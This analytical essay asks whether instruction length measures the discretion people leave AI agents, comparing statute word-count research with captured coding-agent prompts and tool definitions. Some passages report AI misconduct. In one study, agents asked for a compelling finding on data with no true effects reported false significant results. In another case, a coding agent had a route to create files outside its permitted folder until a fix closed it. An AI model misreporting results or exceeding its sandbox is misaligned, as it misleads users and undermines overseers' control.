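# Instruction length as a measure of the discretion people leave to AI agents

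## Discretion, constraint and the texts an AI agent reads

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as fixing a software fault or settling a customer's complaint. People steer agents largely through written instructions, which range from one sentence to many pages. An agent's discretion, its freedom to choose what to do, is hard to observe. Instruction length, which is easily counted in words or a similar unit, can serve as a proxy for it. This use depends on the claim that longer instructions leave the agent less freedom.

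The idea of measuring discretion by length comes from the study of legislation. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking*, argue that vague statutes give officials a larger part in making policy than specific ones do, and they used word counts to measure the difference. Specificity, which is how narrowly a text fixes what to do in a given situation, is a different property from length. The conclusion of *Deliberate Discretion* (2002), the book that contains the chapter, describes a Texas law on managed health care as both longer and more specific. Whether length and specificity also go together in the texts that govern AI agents is an open question.

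### What an agent reads

A language model on its own only produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how that text leads to actions. The model writes a call to a tool, the surrounding system executes the call, and the result may go back to the model as new input. Engineers call the surrounding system the harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a harness to have a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's input; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys.

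In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, an agent small enough to read in full at 1,471 lines of code. In every round, Ark sends the model standing instructions, the task, the project's instruction file if it has one, a summary of the files and searches so far, and a record of the last four rounds. Each reply from the model requests one action. Ark runs it, stores the output and starts the next round. The process ends when the requested action is "finish" or the rounds run out.

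The texts that reach an agent have different writers:

| Text | Usual writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer of the agent | Standing instructions placed before any user request: the agent's role, the form of its replies, limits on what it may do |
| Tool definition | Developer of the agent or of the tool | The tool's name, the format of its arguments and a description of its use |
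| Context file | Team that owns a software project | Conventions and commands for that project, in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md |
| Policy file | Organisation for which the agent works | Rules the agent must apply, such as a refund policy |
| Task specification | User | The particular job |

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use "instruction stack" to mean the instruction text and tool definitions that a coding agent adds to the user's request. The system prompt is only one part of the stack, and only some of a system prompt consists of rules. For instance, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from modules that include the agent's persona and facts about the machine as well as behavioural rules.

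Task specifications differ most in how much they decide in advance. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes researchers who hand a data analysis to an agent. One might name the exact statistical design and supply files on the structure of the data, while another might ask the agent to "find me something interesting". When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. A valid test fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. Asking for a compelling finding also encourages a striking answer, so the openness of the request need not be the only cause of these high rates. Specifying the analysis fully in advance would avoid this kind of error but, as Gunsilius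 and colleagues point out, would also limit the flexibility that makes the agents useful. People may therefore keep an instruction short on purpose, to give the agent discretion.

### Words, characters and tokens

Length is commonly measured in words, characters or tokens. A word is a string of characters between spaces. A character is a single letter, digit, punctuation mark or space. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, often a whole short word, sometimes a piece of a long one or a punctuation mark.

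The sentence "Refund no more than $50 per order." has 7 words and 34 characters. A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) would produce 9 tokens if it split off the dollar sign and the full stop and kept each word and number whole. Another model's tokenizer might produce 10. Token counts are therefore reliably comparable only when they come from the same tokenizer. Character counts don't depend on the tokenizer, and they also work for text without clear words, such as the argument formats in tool definitions.

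### Discretion and constraint as sets

*Understanding discretion in modern policing* (Bronitt and Stenning, 2011) starts from a much-cited definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, under which a public officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave a free choice among possible courses of action or inaction. Applied to AI agents, this means that an agent that may decline a job has more discretion than one that must finish it, because inaction counts as a choice. The effective limits on an agent also include whatever its software makes impossible.

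For an AI agent, then, discretion is the range of actions it may choose among without breaking an instruction. Constraint is the reduction of that range by an instruction or by a technical limit. Sets make this exact for a text. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the agent in a given situation, and *A*(*T*) the subset that a text *T* permits. The constraint that *T* imposes is the share of *A* it takes away:

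constraint = 1 − |*A*(*T*)| / |*A*|

The bars stand for the number of actions in a set. A text that forbids nothing scores 0, and a text that allows one action in a hundred scores 0.99. A score of exactly 1 means that no action satisfies the text, which happens when strict rules contradict each other, so it should be read as a fault in the text rather than as perfect control.

The formula defines the quantity that a word count is supposed to stand in for. It was made for this question and is not an established measure. Nobody could compute it for most working agents, because nobody can list *A*. For example, a coding agent with command-line access has as many possible actions as there are commands to type.

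Economists have tried to measure how much freedom of choice people have. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, which first appeared in 1990, Pattanaik and Xu (2016) showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must judge freedom of choice by counting the available options, a principle they themselves call naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, compares counting with a more cautious method, set inclusion, which ranks one person as at least as free as another only if the first has every option the second has. Counting ranks every pair of people, while set inclusion leaves many pairs unranked, but Foster finds counting profoundly arbitrary because it ignores what the options are worth.

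Set inclusion gives the strongest support for the claim that longer instructions leave less discretion. When a writer adds a rule that forbids or requires something, every action that satisfies the longer text also satisfies the shorter one, so the set of permitted actions either shrinks or stays the same. This follows from the definition, without counting actions. But it holds only when one text extends the other, and only for additions of that type. Adding "except for damaged goods" to the refund sentence makes the text four words longer but permits more actions. Two texts by different writers will usually permit overlapping sets of actions, with neither set containing the other, so inclusion cannot rank them.

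Another difficulty is that *A*(*T*) depends on the reader as well as the text. Bronitt and Stenning separate discretion from interpretive judgment. At a road crash, for example, an officer first judges whether the facts amount to careless driving, and only then has discretion over what to do about it. Similarly, an agent may first have to decide whether a cracked phone counts as "damaged goods". Its reading determines the permitted set, and its discretion is the choice within that set. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, without explicit guidance on interpretation, models differ in their default readings of the same rule.

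Broad principles fit the scheme even less well, because a longer list of them can leave more to the reader's judgment, the opposite of what the length claim predicts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the people and programs that judge which of two model answers is better, a step in training language models. It defines "alignment discretion" as the latitude left to those judges, and finds that it arises when principles conflict or fail to decide the case. One of its examples has three principles for answering a health question: be accurate, refer the user to experts, and reduce the user's anxiety. Different rankings of the three favour different answers. If the only principle were to refer the user to experts, the judge would have less to decide.

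### A refund agent, worked through

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. A customer wants money back on a $200 order, and the agent can refund any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $200, so it has 201 possible actions. The shop's policy file contains the seven-word sentence from above, "Refund no more than $50 per order." This rule allows 51 of the 201 amounts, so the constraint is 1 − 51/201, or about 0.75.

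Now suppose the shop had instead written 200 words on tone, telling the agent to greet the customer by name, apologise once, avoid slang and keep its paragraphs short. These instructions don't limit the amount, but another line in the text, that no conversation should end in a flat refusal, rules out paying nothing. That leaves 200 amounts and a constraint of 0.005. The text on tone is about 29 times as long as the cap but removes only one amount, compared with the cap's 150.

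The example was built to show the gap, and its numbers depend on that design. If the order had cost $40, the cap would have removed nothing. Across a day on which half the orders cost $40 and half cost $200, the cap's average constraint would be about 0.37. How the actions are described matters just as much. If they are listed as five kinds (refuse, refund in part, refund in full, send a replacement, pass the case to a person), the cap on the $200 order removes only the full refund, so the constraint is 0.20 instead of the 0.75 from the dollar count. Foster's arbitrariness therefore arises even with only one rule.

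Guidance on tone also constrains the agent. If the actions being counted are the possible messages to the customer, the guidance rules out a great many of them and the cap rules out very few. A shop more worried about its reputation than its revenue could reasonably measure constraint that way. Anyone claiming that one text constrains more than another has to decide first which actions to count, and counting words skips that step.

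### Intended, written and actual constraint

People can read a word count as evidence of three kinds of constraint. *Intended* constraint is how much the writer wanted to limit the agent, and evidence for it comes from the writer or from drafting records. *Written* constraint is how much the text limits the agent, which the formula above describes, and assessing it requires reading the rules. *Actual* constraint is how much the limits change what the agent does, and assessing it requires observing the agent's behaviour.

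Ark's system prompt grew longer as Valente sought more control over the agent. The first version had 13 lines, and the one he published has 33. Along the way, he noticed that the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so he added a requirement to read each file first. But he also had a reason to keep the prompt short. Ark resends it with every request, so each extra line adds expense and delay, and he advises keeping it as concise as possible while still ensuring that the agent works correctly. A developer with these concerns may write a short prompt even when they want tight control.

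In Ark, some written rules don't constrain the model by themselves, and the code imposes some limits that the prompt doesn't mention. The system prompt prescribes an exact form for every reply and forbids one particular field. Models sometimes break the rule anyway, but Ark's code ultimately enforces it by checking each reply, returning a faulty one with a request for correction, and stopping the run if the second attempt also fails. The prompt also tells the model to treat the project folder as the only valid place for files, but Ark's tools already check every path and refuse anything outside a temporary copy of that folder. Deleting this instruction would shorten the prompt without letting the agent reach any more files. The prompt doesn't mention the test command, yet the model has no discretion over it because Ark always runs the same one.

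The refund cap would also be redundant if the agent never paid more than $50 even without it. The rule would still score 0.75 for the $200 order, but the shop's refunds would not change.

Human readers also respond differently to the same kind of text. In *State Supreme Courts and the Effects of Statutory Constraint*, Randazzo, Waterman and Fix compared the length of American state statutes with the votes of state supreme court judges from 1995 to 1998. Longer, more detailed statutes significantly limited the discretion of liberal judges but made it easier for conservative judges to vote along ideological lines. These votes are not evidence about language models, but they show that word count can track constraint for one group of readers and be misleading for another, so a result for one model would need to be checked again on the next.

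## How word counts came to measure discretion in statutes

Research on how politicians control government agencies had mostly looked at the US Congress, and a single legislature can't show how the design of legislatures affects the laws they write. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) compared American states, which differ in how much they pay legislators, in which party controls which institution, and in what legislators can do to an agency apart from passing laws. The paper used these differences to study when legislators write detailed laws to limit an agency's discretion. It measured discretion by the number of words in a law, because it needed a measure that could be compared across states.

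### Counting new words in Medicaid laws

They kept to one subject, Medicaid, the public programme that pays for medical care for Americans with low incomes. Every state takes part and follows federal guidelines, but each decides many things itself, including who is eligible and how much doctors and hospitals are paid. Because the subject was the same everywhere, a higher word count in one state couldn't simply reflect a more complicated area of policy. Medicaid payments had also risen from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996, so legislators everywhere had a reason to act. The two main parties disagreed about the programme, which made it likely that a legislature and a governor from different parties would want different things from the health department.

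The procedure had five steps:

1. Search the Lexis legal database for laws of 1995 and 1996 that contain "Medicaid", "medical assistance" or a state's own name for the programme, such as "MediCal" in California.
2. Drop appropriations bills, which set budgets, and any bill that has nothing to do with medical care for Medicaid patients.
3. Where only part of a bill concerns that subject, cut the rest.
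4. Count the new words with a macro in Microsoft Word, using the marks with which Lexis separates added text from older text.
5. Add up the new words for each state.

Counting only new words corrects for a difference in how states publish amendments. Some reprint a whole law to change one line, while others publish only the change. Counting every printed word would make the states that reprint look stricter, even when the amendments were identical. The two counts still correlate at 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Huber and colleagues left out Nebraska, whose legislature has only one chamber, and Virginia, which passed several nearly identical copies of its bills.

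The totals for the remaining 48 states ran from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California, with an average of 24,681. California's total is high partly because the state passes many laws for single counties, such as laws authorising a new health organisation in each. Passing ten such laws instead of one multiplies the word count by about ten without necessarily leaving any official with fewer choices. The main results stayed significant when the researchers removed California.

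The researchers would have preferred to code the content of every bill, but they judged this impossible in practice because the laws ran to more than 1.1 million words. They read dozens of bills instead and concluded that length was a good, if imperfect, measure of discretion. They illustrate this with two bills on managed care, in which an organisation arranges patients' treatment and tries to control its cost. Alaska's bill, at just over 600 words, told the health department to set up at least two pilot projects in mainly urban areas and let it decide which patients would have to take part. The Massachusetts bill used more than 3,000 words for a similar scheme. It specified who should enrol, how to enrol chronically ill, disabled and long-term unemployed people, when to refuse an applicant, how to notify potential patients and what clinics in schools should do. Massachusetts legislators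 had therefore made most of the design choices that Alaska's bill left to officials.

Two bills can show that longer laws are sometimes more specific, but not how often. Huber and Shipan's 2002 book applied the method more widely, to state laws on Medicaid managed care and to European labour laws. Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, an archived set of unsigned student notes whose host doesn't vouch for their accuracy, reports that longer statutes generally contained more language about what to do than about procedure, meaning how an agency must go about its work, and that procedural language was rarer still in Europe. It also reports that the number of words on different issues within a law rose together, so a law with many words on patients tended to have many on doctors and hospitals. The extra length therefore didn't come from a single section. But a drafter who writes at length about everything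 would produce the same pattern without being any more specific, so this correlation can't settle whether length measures constraint. Huber and Shipan also point out that statutes may describe problems as well as solutions, and a description of a problem adds words without forbidding anything.

### Who writes long laws

Word counts also had to vary as a theory of politics predicted. An agency's staff usually know more about their subject than legislators do, so legislators who trust the agency gain by leaving choices to it. But the further politicians' aims are from those of officials, the stronger the incentive to manage policy through the details of a statute, as Huber and Shipan (2002) explain in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*. In the American states, governors strongly influence agencies, so Huber and colleagues expected conflict when the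 governor and the legislature came from different parties.

Legislators who want detail may be unable to write it. Many hold part-time, poorly paid seats and have other jobs, which leaves them little time to learn a subject, so the researchers used legislators' pay as a measure of capacity. The two chambers also have to agree on a text, and a chamber held by the governor's party has little reason to restrict the governor's officials. Legislators may also have an easier means of control. In some states they can cancel an agency's rules, a power called the legislative veto, so they have less need to spell everything out in advance.

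The researchers tested these predictions with a linear regression, which estimates how many words go with each factor. The figures in the table are calculated from their published estimates for 38 states outside the South. Each figure is the difference in new words from a state where the governor's party controls both chambers and Medicaid spending per person is the same.

| Legislators' yearly pay | Other party holds both chambers, no veto | Other party holds both chambers, with veto | Each party holds one chamber |
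|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,400 | −27,900 | −14,900 |
| $30,000 | +42,600 | +17,100 | −4,700 |
| $50,000 | +87,600 | +62,100 | +5,500 |

Conflict with the governor is therefore associated with much longer laws only where legislators have the capacity to write them and can agree with each other. When legislators are paid $10,000 a year, a legislature wholly opposed to the governor is predicted to add slightly fewer words than one that shares the governor's party. These estimates are rough because they come from 38 cases, and those for split legislatures are especially imprecise.

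A short law can thus mean that legislators trusted the agency, lacked the time or knowledge to write more, couldn't agree, or could control the agency in another way. In *Legislatures, Courts, and Statutory Control of the Bureaucracy across the U.S. States*, McGrath (2013) also counted words added to Medicaid laws in 1995 and 1996, and found that state legislatures wrote the longest statutes when the chance that state courts would intervene on their behalf was moderate. A short prompt is just as ambiguous, because developers of AI agents also have other means of control, such as permissions and training.

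Huber and colleagues considered whether high word counts reflected more policy change rather than more control. They adjusted for the size of each state's Medicaid programme and for recent changes in party control, and the main results held. But when they estimated the effects separately for southern states, they found no support for the theory there. They had expected a weaker effect, because southern Democrats were more conservative than other Democrats and so differed less from Republicans.

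The regressions are evidence that length tracks intended constraint, which is how much legislators wanted to limit discretion. The researchers call their variable a measure of legislative *efforts* to limit discretion, and they didn't observe what the health departments later did. Their evidence on written constraint comes from their own reading of the bills.

### What a word costs the writer

The theory also assumes that detail takes effort. If it didn't, legislators who trust judges would have no reason to keep a law short. *Leximetrics* (Cooter and Ginsburg 2002), a preliminary draft that compares the length of laws across Europe, builds this assumption into a simple game. Judges are either easy or hard for the legislature to control. Legislators know which, and choose a short law or a long one. Judges then choose the length of their opinions. The legislature's payoff is 2 if the law works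 as it intended and 0 if judges substitute their own wishes. A long law prevents the substitution but reduces the payoff by 1.

If the cost of detail is *c* instead of 1, the legislature's payoffs are:

| | Judges easy to control | Judges hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Short law | 2 | 0 |
| Long law | 2 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

With Cooter and Ginsburg's cost of 1 for a long law, legislators do best with a short law when judges are easy to control (2 against 1) and a long one when they are not (1 against 0), so length reveals distrust. Their draft doesn't vary the cost, but the same table can be used to work out what would happen if it changed. At a cost of 3, a long law always brings −1, so legislators write a short one even if they distrust the judges. This is the case of low capacity. At a cost of 0, a long law always brings 2, so legislators who trust the judges no longer gain from brevity.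 Length is then weak evidence of what the writer feared. Developers who let an AI write their instructions at almost no cost are close to this case. Their long instructions could still constrain the AI that reads them, because the protection that detail gives in the game doesn't depend on the cost of writing it.

Cooter and Ginsburg note that lawyers who charge by the hour are likely to prefer longer documents. In their data, each additional lawyer per 10,000 inhabitants was associated with about 64 more words in a type of agreement between companies and their workers. That result covers only about a dozen countries and may reflect other national differences rather than lawyers' incentives.

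### The same directive in different countries

Cooter and Ginsburg wrote their draft mainly to find out whether some countries write systematically more specific laws than others. European Union directives let them hold the subject constant, because a directive sets a result that member states must achieve and each state passes its own law to achieve it. One directive required companies with more than 1,000 workers and offices in more than one member state to set up works councils, through which companies inform and consult employees. The corresponding law had 509 words in Norway and 20,676 in the UK, about 41 times as many.

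Languages differ in how many words they need, so the researchers obtained English versions of the laws where they could and corrected the other counts using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in many languages. It has 1,741 words in English, 1,272 in Finnish and 1,936 in French. They therefore multiply the word count of a Finnish law by 1,741/1,272, or 1.37, and that of a French law by 0.90. The correction differs by a factor of only about 1.5 between the most and least compact languages they examined, so language can't explain a gap of 41 to 1.

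Countries' laws may differ in length partly because they put the details in different places. Cooter and Ginsburg note that a state can sometimes carry out a directive through an agreement between employers and unions, or by referring to the directive without restating it. Also, only some of the extra words in a longer law may limit discretion. The Spanish works council law (10,351 words) has about a page on degrees of violation and their punishments, while the Danish law (3,015 words) covers punishment in one sentence, so the Spanish law is clearly more specific on that subject. But it also contains a long section on the purposes of the legislation, which need not limit anyone's choices.

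Cooter and Ginsburg tested whether countries that write long laws in one area also do so in others by comparing the lengths of laws on works councils, liability for faulty products, electronic commerce and immigration. The three strongest correlations were 0.74 between works councils and immigration, 0.62 between works councils and product liability, and 0.53 between product liability and immigration. Correlations with electronic commerce, for which data were incomplete, ranged from 0.11 to 0.23.

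The strong correlations depend heavily on the UK, which has the longest law in all three areas, often by a wide margin. Without the UK, the correlations are about 0.18, 0.14 and −0.24. The draft says the results are robust to leaving out outliers, except for one correlation that turns negative, but its figures don't support this when the outlier is the UK. They offer little evidence of consistent differences among the other 14 countries.

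The political explanation also has only weak support. Cooter and Ginsburg expected parliaments that pass laws easily to write shorter ones, because they can quickly correct a judge who misreads a law. Laws were shorter in countries whose parliaments passed more bills, but with only 14 countries, none of these relationships reached the usual 95% level of statistical confidence.

### A speed limit in thirteen words

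Short rules can be exact, like the seven-word refund cap in the previous section. Cooter and Ginsburg raise this objection to their own measure, using a traffic rule as their example: "cars shall not travel on the interstate faster than 55 miles an hour". They reply that among laws on the same subject, longer ones should still tend to be more specific.

The reply doesn't hold for single sentences. A law could instead read, "Drivers shall travel at a speed that is reasonable and prudent in view of the traffic, the weather and the condition of the road." This has 24 words against the original's 13, yet it leaves the driver far more choice. The reply is more convincing for long texts, where many such cases can average out. A few terse or wordy provisions will hardly affect a Medicaid total of 25,000 words. In a system prompt of a few dozen lines, one exact number or one rambling sentence can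 skew the comparison.

### Drafting customs

Laws may also differ in length because countries have different customs for writing them. In *Law and the Construction of Policy*, a conference draft, Page examined 1,150 laws that five national legislatures passed in 2014. He set aside budgets, treaties, the naming of post offices and similar cases, which left 902. The average length was 26,002 words in the UK, 13,420 in France, 6,129 in the United States, 3,858 in Germany and an estimated 625 in Sweden.

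Swedish courts interpret a law using both its text and the reports, debates and statements that preceded it. Drafters can therefore leave things out of the statute without leaving them undecided, and a word count of the statute misses text that limits how it can be applied. Page thinks such conventions, which legislators have little control over, may explain much of what researchers have taken for deliberate delegation. He also points to boilerplate and verbosity, and doubts that any correction for style can fix the measure.

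Sweden merged 21 county police forces into one national force with a law of 597 words, while the 1964 Act that reorganised the police in England and Wales had 29,000, a ratio of about 49 to 1. Sweden also issued two regulations of about 1,100 and 3,600 words. Including them lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1, but including the British regulations, which Page describes as much longer than the Swedish ones, would raise it again.

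His averages are less damaging to the original procedure than they appear, because they depend on how a country divides its legislation into separate laws. Sweden passed 678 of the 902 laws, many of them small amendments. Multiplying the number of laws by their average length gives about 424,000 words for Sweden and 598,000 for the UK. The British total is about 1.4 times the Swedish one, but the average British law is about 42 times as long as the average Swedish law. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up all new words on one subject.

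They also stayed within one country, which should reduce differences in custom, though California's county laws show that some remain. The objection is stronger against comparisons between countries, and Cooter and Ginsburg's own data support it. Before the works council laws took effect, many multinationals had signed private agreements with their workers. These tended to be longer in countries that later passed longer laws, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 0.70 without the UK. Companies have no courts or agencies to rein in, so a more natural explanation than a legislature's distrust is a shared national habit of writing or the influence of local lawyers. However, some of the national averages are based on as few as two agreements.

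A possible reply from Cooter and Ginsburg is that politics may have created the drafting customs. On their account, English judges protected their independence by reading statutes narrowly, and Parliament responded by writing more detailed ones. Even if this is right, drafters who follow the custom today may not distrust anyone in particular. Word counts are therefore safest for comparing texts by writers with the same habits. For AI agents, comparing two prompts from one development team is safer than comparing prompts from two teams.

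### Longer texts that give more power

A law can also be long because it gives an agency a lot to do. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, define discretion as delegation (the authority granted to an agency) minus constraint (the limits on using that authority). For example, Congress might authorise the Environmental Protection Agency to set the permitted level of a chemical in waste water, which gives the agency a choice it didn't have before. If Congress adds that the level must be between 100 and 500 parts per million, it narrows that choice. Both provisions make the law longer, so a word count can't distinguish delegation from constraint.

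In the notation of the previous section, a constraint shrinks the permitted set *A*(*T*), but a grant of authority enlarges *A*, the set of actions open to the agency before any constraint applies. A tool definition can likewise add words to an AI agent's instruction stack while enlarging the set of actions open to the agent.

Each year, committees of Congress write reports that instruct agencies on how to spend their money. Bolton and Thrower compared the length of these instructions with the amount each agency received for fiscal years 1980 to 2013, and found that a budget 1% larger went with instructions about 0.4% longer. At that rate, an agency with twice the money of another would get instructions about 32% longer, but would also have about 52% more money per page of instructions. The richer agency would therefore have more discretion by Bolton and Thrower's measure, which divides dollars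 by pages, but less if discretion were judged by length alone.

Their measure also has weaknesses. Money is only one kind of authority, and the measure still uses the number of pages to represent constraint, so wordy drafting can distort it. But Page's comparison gives a similar result. He searched for phrases that give the executive power to make regulations and found them in 19 of 23 British laws and 40 of 50 French ones, compared with 17 of 48 German laws and 11 of 56 new Swedish ones. By this measure, Britain and France, which had the longest laws on average in Europe, delegated most often. However, longer laws are more likely to contain any given phrase, and Page warns against relying on such counts because ministers' powers outside the statutes also differ between countries.

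The objection matters most when a longer text comes with a larger job, and less when the agencies or agents being compared start with the same powers. Another advantage of the Medicaid design is that state health departments all ran versions of one programme.

### Coding the content instead

Researchers who want to separate grants of power from limits on it have to look at what the text contains. Bolton and Thrower describe a method that David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran published in 1999. It codes summaries of major American laws. The delegation ratio is the share of a law's main provisions that give the executive significant authority. The constraint ratio is the share of 14 types of constraint, such as deadlines and reporting duties, that appear in the law. Discretion is then:

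discretion = delegation ratio × (1 − constraint ratio)

A law in which half the provisions delegate and 7 of the 14 constraints appear would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

This method corrects the main fault of a word count but introduces others. It counts types of constraint, not instances, so a law with a hundred deadlines scores as less constrained than one with a single deadline and a single reporting duty. The summaries it relies on also leave things out. A 1968 law scored zero for delegation, yet Bolton and Thrower found that it let the director of the federal budget office move vacant posts between agencies as he thought necessary.

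Lauterbach (2021), in *Signals from the Hill*, imagines two 1,000-word bills on sexual assault in the military. One creates an advisory group and orders a study. The other sets up procedures for reporting and judging cases, fixes punishments and demands regular data. A word count gives both the same score. To tell such bills apart, Lauterbach used software to search the full texts, rather than summaries, of 13,770 US House bills for key words and phrases that signal more than thirty policy tools, including fines, grants, deadlines and reporting duties. Her scores record which of these tools a bill uses, and she doesn't present them as a direct measure of the discretion it leaves.

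## Choosing which text to count

Lauterbach could search thousands of bills because each bill is a single published document. The harness assembles an AI agent's instructions only when it sends a request to the model, and companies publish few of these instructions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that Anthropic is the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Even Anthropic doesn't publish the one for its coding agent, Claude Code, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Anyone counting an agent's instructions therefore has to decide which texts to include, and may have to intercept them first.

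### Intercepting the first request

Paixão and colleagues did this for five coding agents: Claude Code, Codex (from OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), Qwen Code (Alibaba) and OpenCode (Anomaly). They installed all 1,911 stable releases published before 25 August 2026, each in a fresh, isolated environment with an empty working folder. They redirected the agents' requests to their own server and gave every release the same user prompt, "I AM THE USER PROMPT". The server saved the first request to the main model that contained this prompt. Some agents first request a session title from a helper model, so the server answered those requests with a fixed title. The procedure worked for 1,886 releases.

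The first request is the easiest to compare across releases because later requests depend on the model's replies, which differ from run to run. Counting only the first request leaves out any instructions the harness loads later. If the run starts in an empty folder, the count also leaves out the context file that a real project might contain.

The researchers split the instruction text into 349,404 segments, most of them single sentences, and sorted these into twelve categories. Seven categories are for directives, which tell the model what it must, should or may do. Three are for information, such as the date or a list of available skills, and two are for text that only marks the structure of the conversation. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 12,862 segments, and a third settled their differences. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement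 and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, GLM 5.3 Flash, then classified the full set. It matched the human answers on 93.4% of the sample.

The category closest to the everyday sense of constraint is "execution policy", which covers permissions and hard-to-reverse operations. In the median release of each agent, it takes up only 2% to 6% of the instruction text. Guidance on communication, engineering and tool use takes up 73% to 78%. This guidance also limits the agent, much as the advice on tone limited the refund agent's messages. But a researcher who wants to know whether an agent may delete files or publish code will find the answer in a small part of the text.

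### Where the characters are

The latest Claude Code release in the study, 2.1.243, sent a first request of 74,078 characters:

| Part of the request | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 9,517 | 13% |
| Other messages and technical fields | 7,215 | 10% |
| Definitions of 20 tools | 57,346 | 77% |

Counting only the system prompt would capture about an eighth of the total. It would also skew comparisons, because agents divide their text differently. Tool definitions make up 77% of the latest request in Claude Code, 72% in Qwen Code, 63% in OpenCode, about 40% in Codex and 19% in Gemini CLI. Harnesses also put the same kind of text in different places. Valente's Ark describes its tools inside the system prompt, so a count of system prompts would include Ark's tool text but omit most of Claude Code's.

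Tool definitions contain rules that someone reading only the system prompt would miss, so a count can't simply leave them out as technical detail. The description of Claude Code's Workflow tool, which sets several agents to work on one job, is 19,290 characters long, more than all of the agent's instruction text. It allows the model to use the tool only when the user explicitly asks for such a workflow, so the definition both gives the agent a new action and restricts when the agent can take it. In 492 of the 493 captured Claude Code releases, the description of the command-line tool also required the model to credit Claude as co-author of the code it submits.

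Even "the system prompt" may not be one text. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a public list maintained by a software company, contained 515 prompt texts in June 2026. Adding up their lengths would greatly overstate how much the model receives at one time, since 515 texts could hardly fit into 9,517 characters. The list grew from 350 to 515 because Piebald extended its coverage, so the increase doesn't show that Anthropic wrote 165 new texts.

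### A shorter request with more on permissions

Claude Code's latest request is about 2.5 times as long as OpenCode's. Qwen Code had the longest request of the five agents. If longer instructions leave less freedom, Claude Code should be more constrained than OpenCode. Figures published by Paixão and colleagues can be used to check this for permissions and risky operations. The table below counts everything in each request except the tool definitions as instruction text, then multiplies its length by the share that the researchers classified as execution policy. Figures marked "about" are approximate.

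| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request, in characters | 74,078 | 29,387 | 124,873 |
| Tool definitions | 57,346 | about 18,600 | 90,317 |
| Instruction text | about 16,700 | about 10,800 | about 34,600 |
| Share on permissions and risky operations | 2.2% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Characters on permissions and risky operations | about 370 | about 800 | about 4,200 |

OpenCode's request is less than half as long as Claude Code's but contains more than twice as much instruction text on permissions and risky operations. Qwen Code has both the longest request and the most text on those topics, so the two rankings partly agree.

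The remainder slightly overstates the instruction text because it includes technical fields such as the model's name, which take up at most 7% of a request. Even if they took up 7% of OpenCode's request and none of Claude Code's, OpenCode would still have about 650 characters on permissions and risky operations, compared with Claude Code's 370.

Claude Code's lead over OpenCode in instruction text also disappears when information is excluded. About 45% of Claude Code's instruction text is information, mostly lists of skills and other capabilities, compared with 13% of OpenCode's. The rest is directives, about 9,000 characters in Claude Code and 9,400 in OpenCode.

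A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't classify the tool definitions. Claude Code's tool descriptions are about 43,000 characters long, 2.6 times the length of its instruction text. If just 1% of that text dealt with risky operations, Claude Code would match OpenCode, unless OpenCode's tool descriptions also contained such rules. The order of the two agents therefore depends on which characters are counted, and the comparison can't settle which agent has the stricter rules.

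### The request that shrank for a day

In March 2026, release 2.1.69 of Claude Code shortened its captured request by 74%, from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The release replaced 18 tool definitions with one for ToolSearch, which lets the model look up other tools when it needs them. Release 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later.

The set of actions open to the agent had hardly changed, because the model can still use a tool that it has to look up first. Yet total length alone would suggest that Anthropic had given the agent far more freedom and taken it back the next day. The program had even become stricter in some ways. Some organisations allow their agents to reach only approved internet domains, and Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.69 say that Claude Code now blocks other domains automatically for them instead of asking users whether to allow access. Another fix closed a route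 by which the agent could create files outside its working folder. The program itself enforces both limits, so measuring the prompt's length doesn't capture them.

The way the researchers captured the requests may also explain why the tool definitions came back. Anthropic's notes for 2.1.70 describe a fix for errors that occurred when users sent Claude Code's requests through another company's server. After the fix, the program detected such servers and switched off a feature that tool search relies on. Paixão and colleagues redirected every request to their own server, so 2.1.70 may have detected it and sent all the definitions in full. According to Anthropic's documentation, tool search stayed off by default when requests were redirected until release 2.1.304, which came after the last release studied. A user connected directly to Anthropic may therefore have sent the model fewer than 57,346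 characters of tool definitions. This is an inference from the release notes, not a finding of the study. Repeating the capture with tool search switched on by hand would test it.

Tool definitions also account for most of the growth over longer periods. Between the first and last captured releases, requests became 7.8 times as long in Codex, 4.5 times in Qwen Code, 2.3 times in Claude Code and 1.4 times in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code and Qwen Code, more than four-fifths of the added characters were tool definitions. A single Qwen Code release added 65,282 characters of tool definitions, about twice the length of the agent's instruction text. OpenCode's request shrank by almost a quarter, but its text on permissions and risky operations did not shrink.

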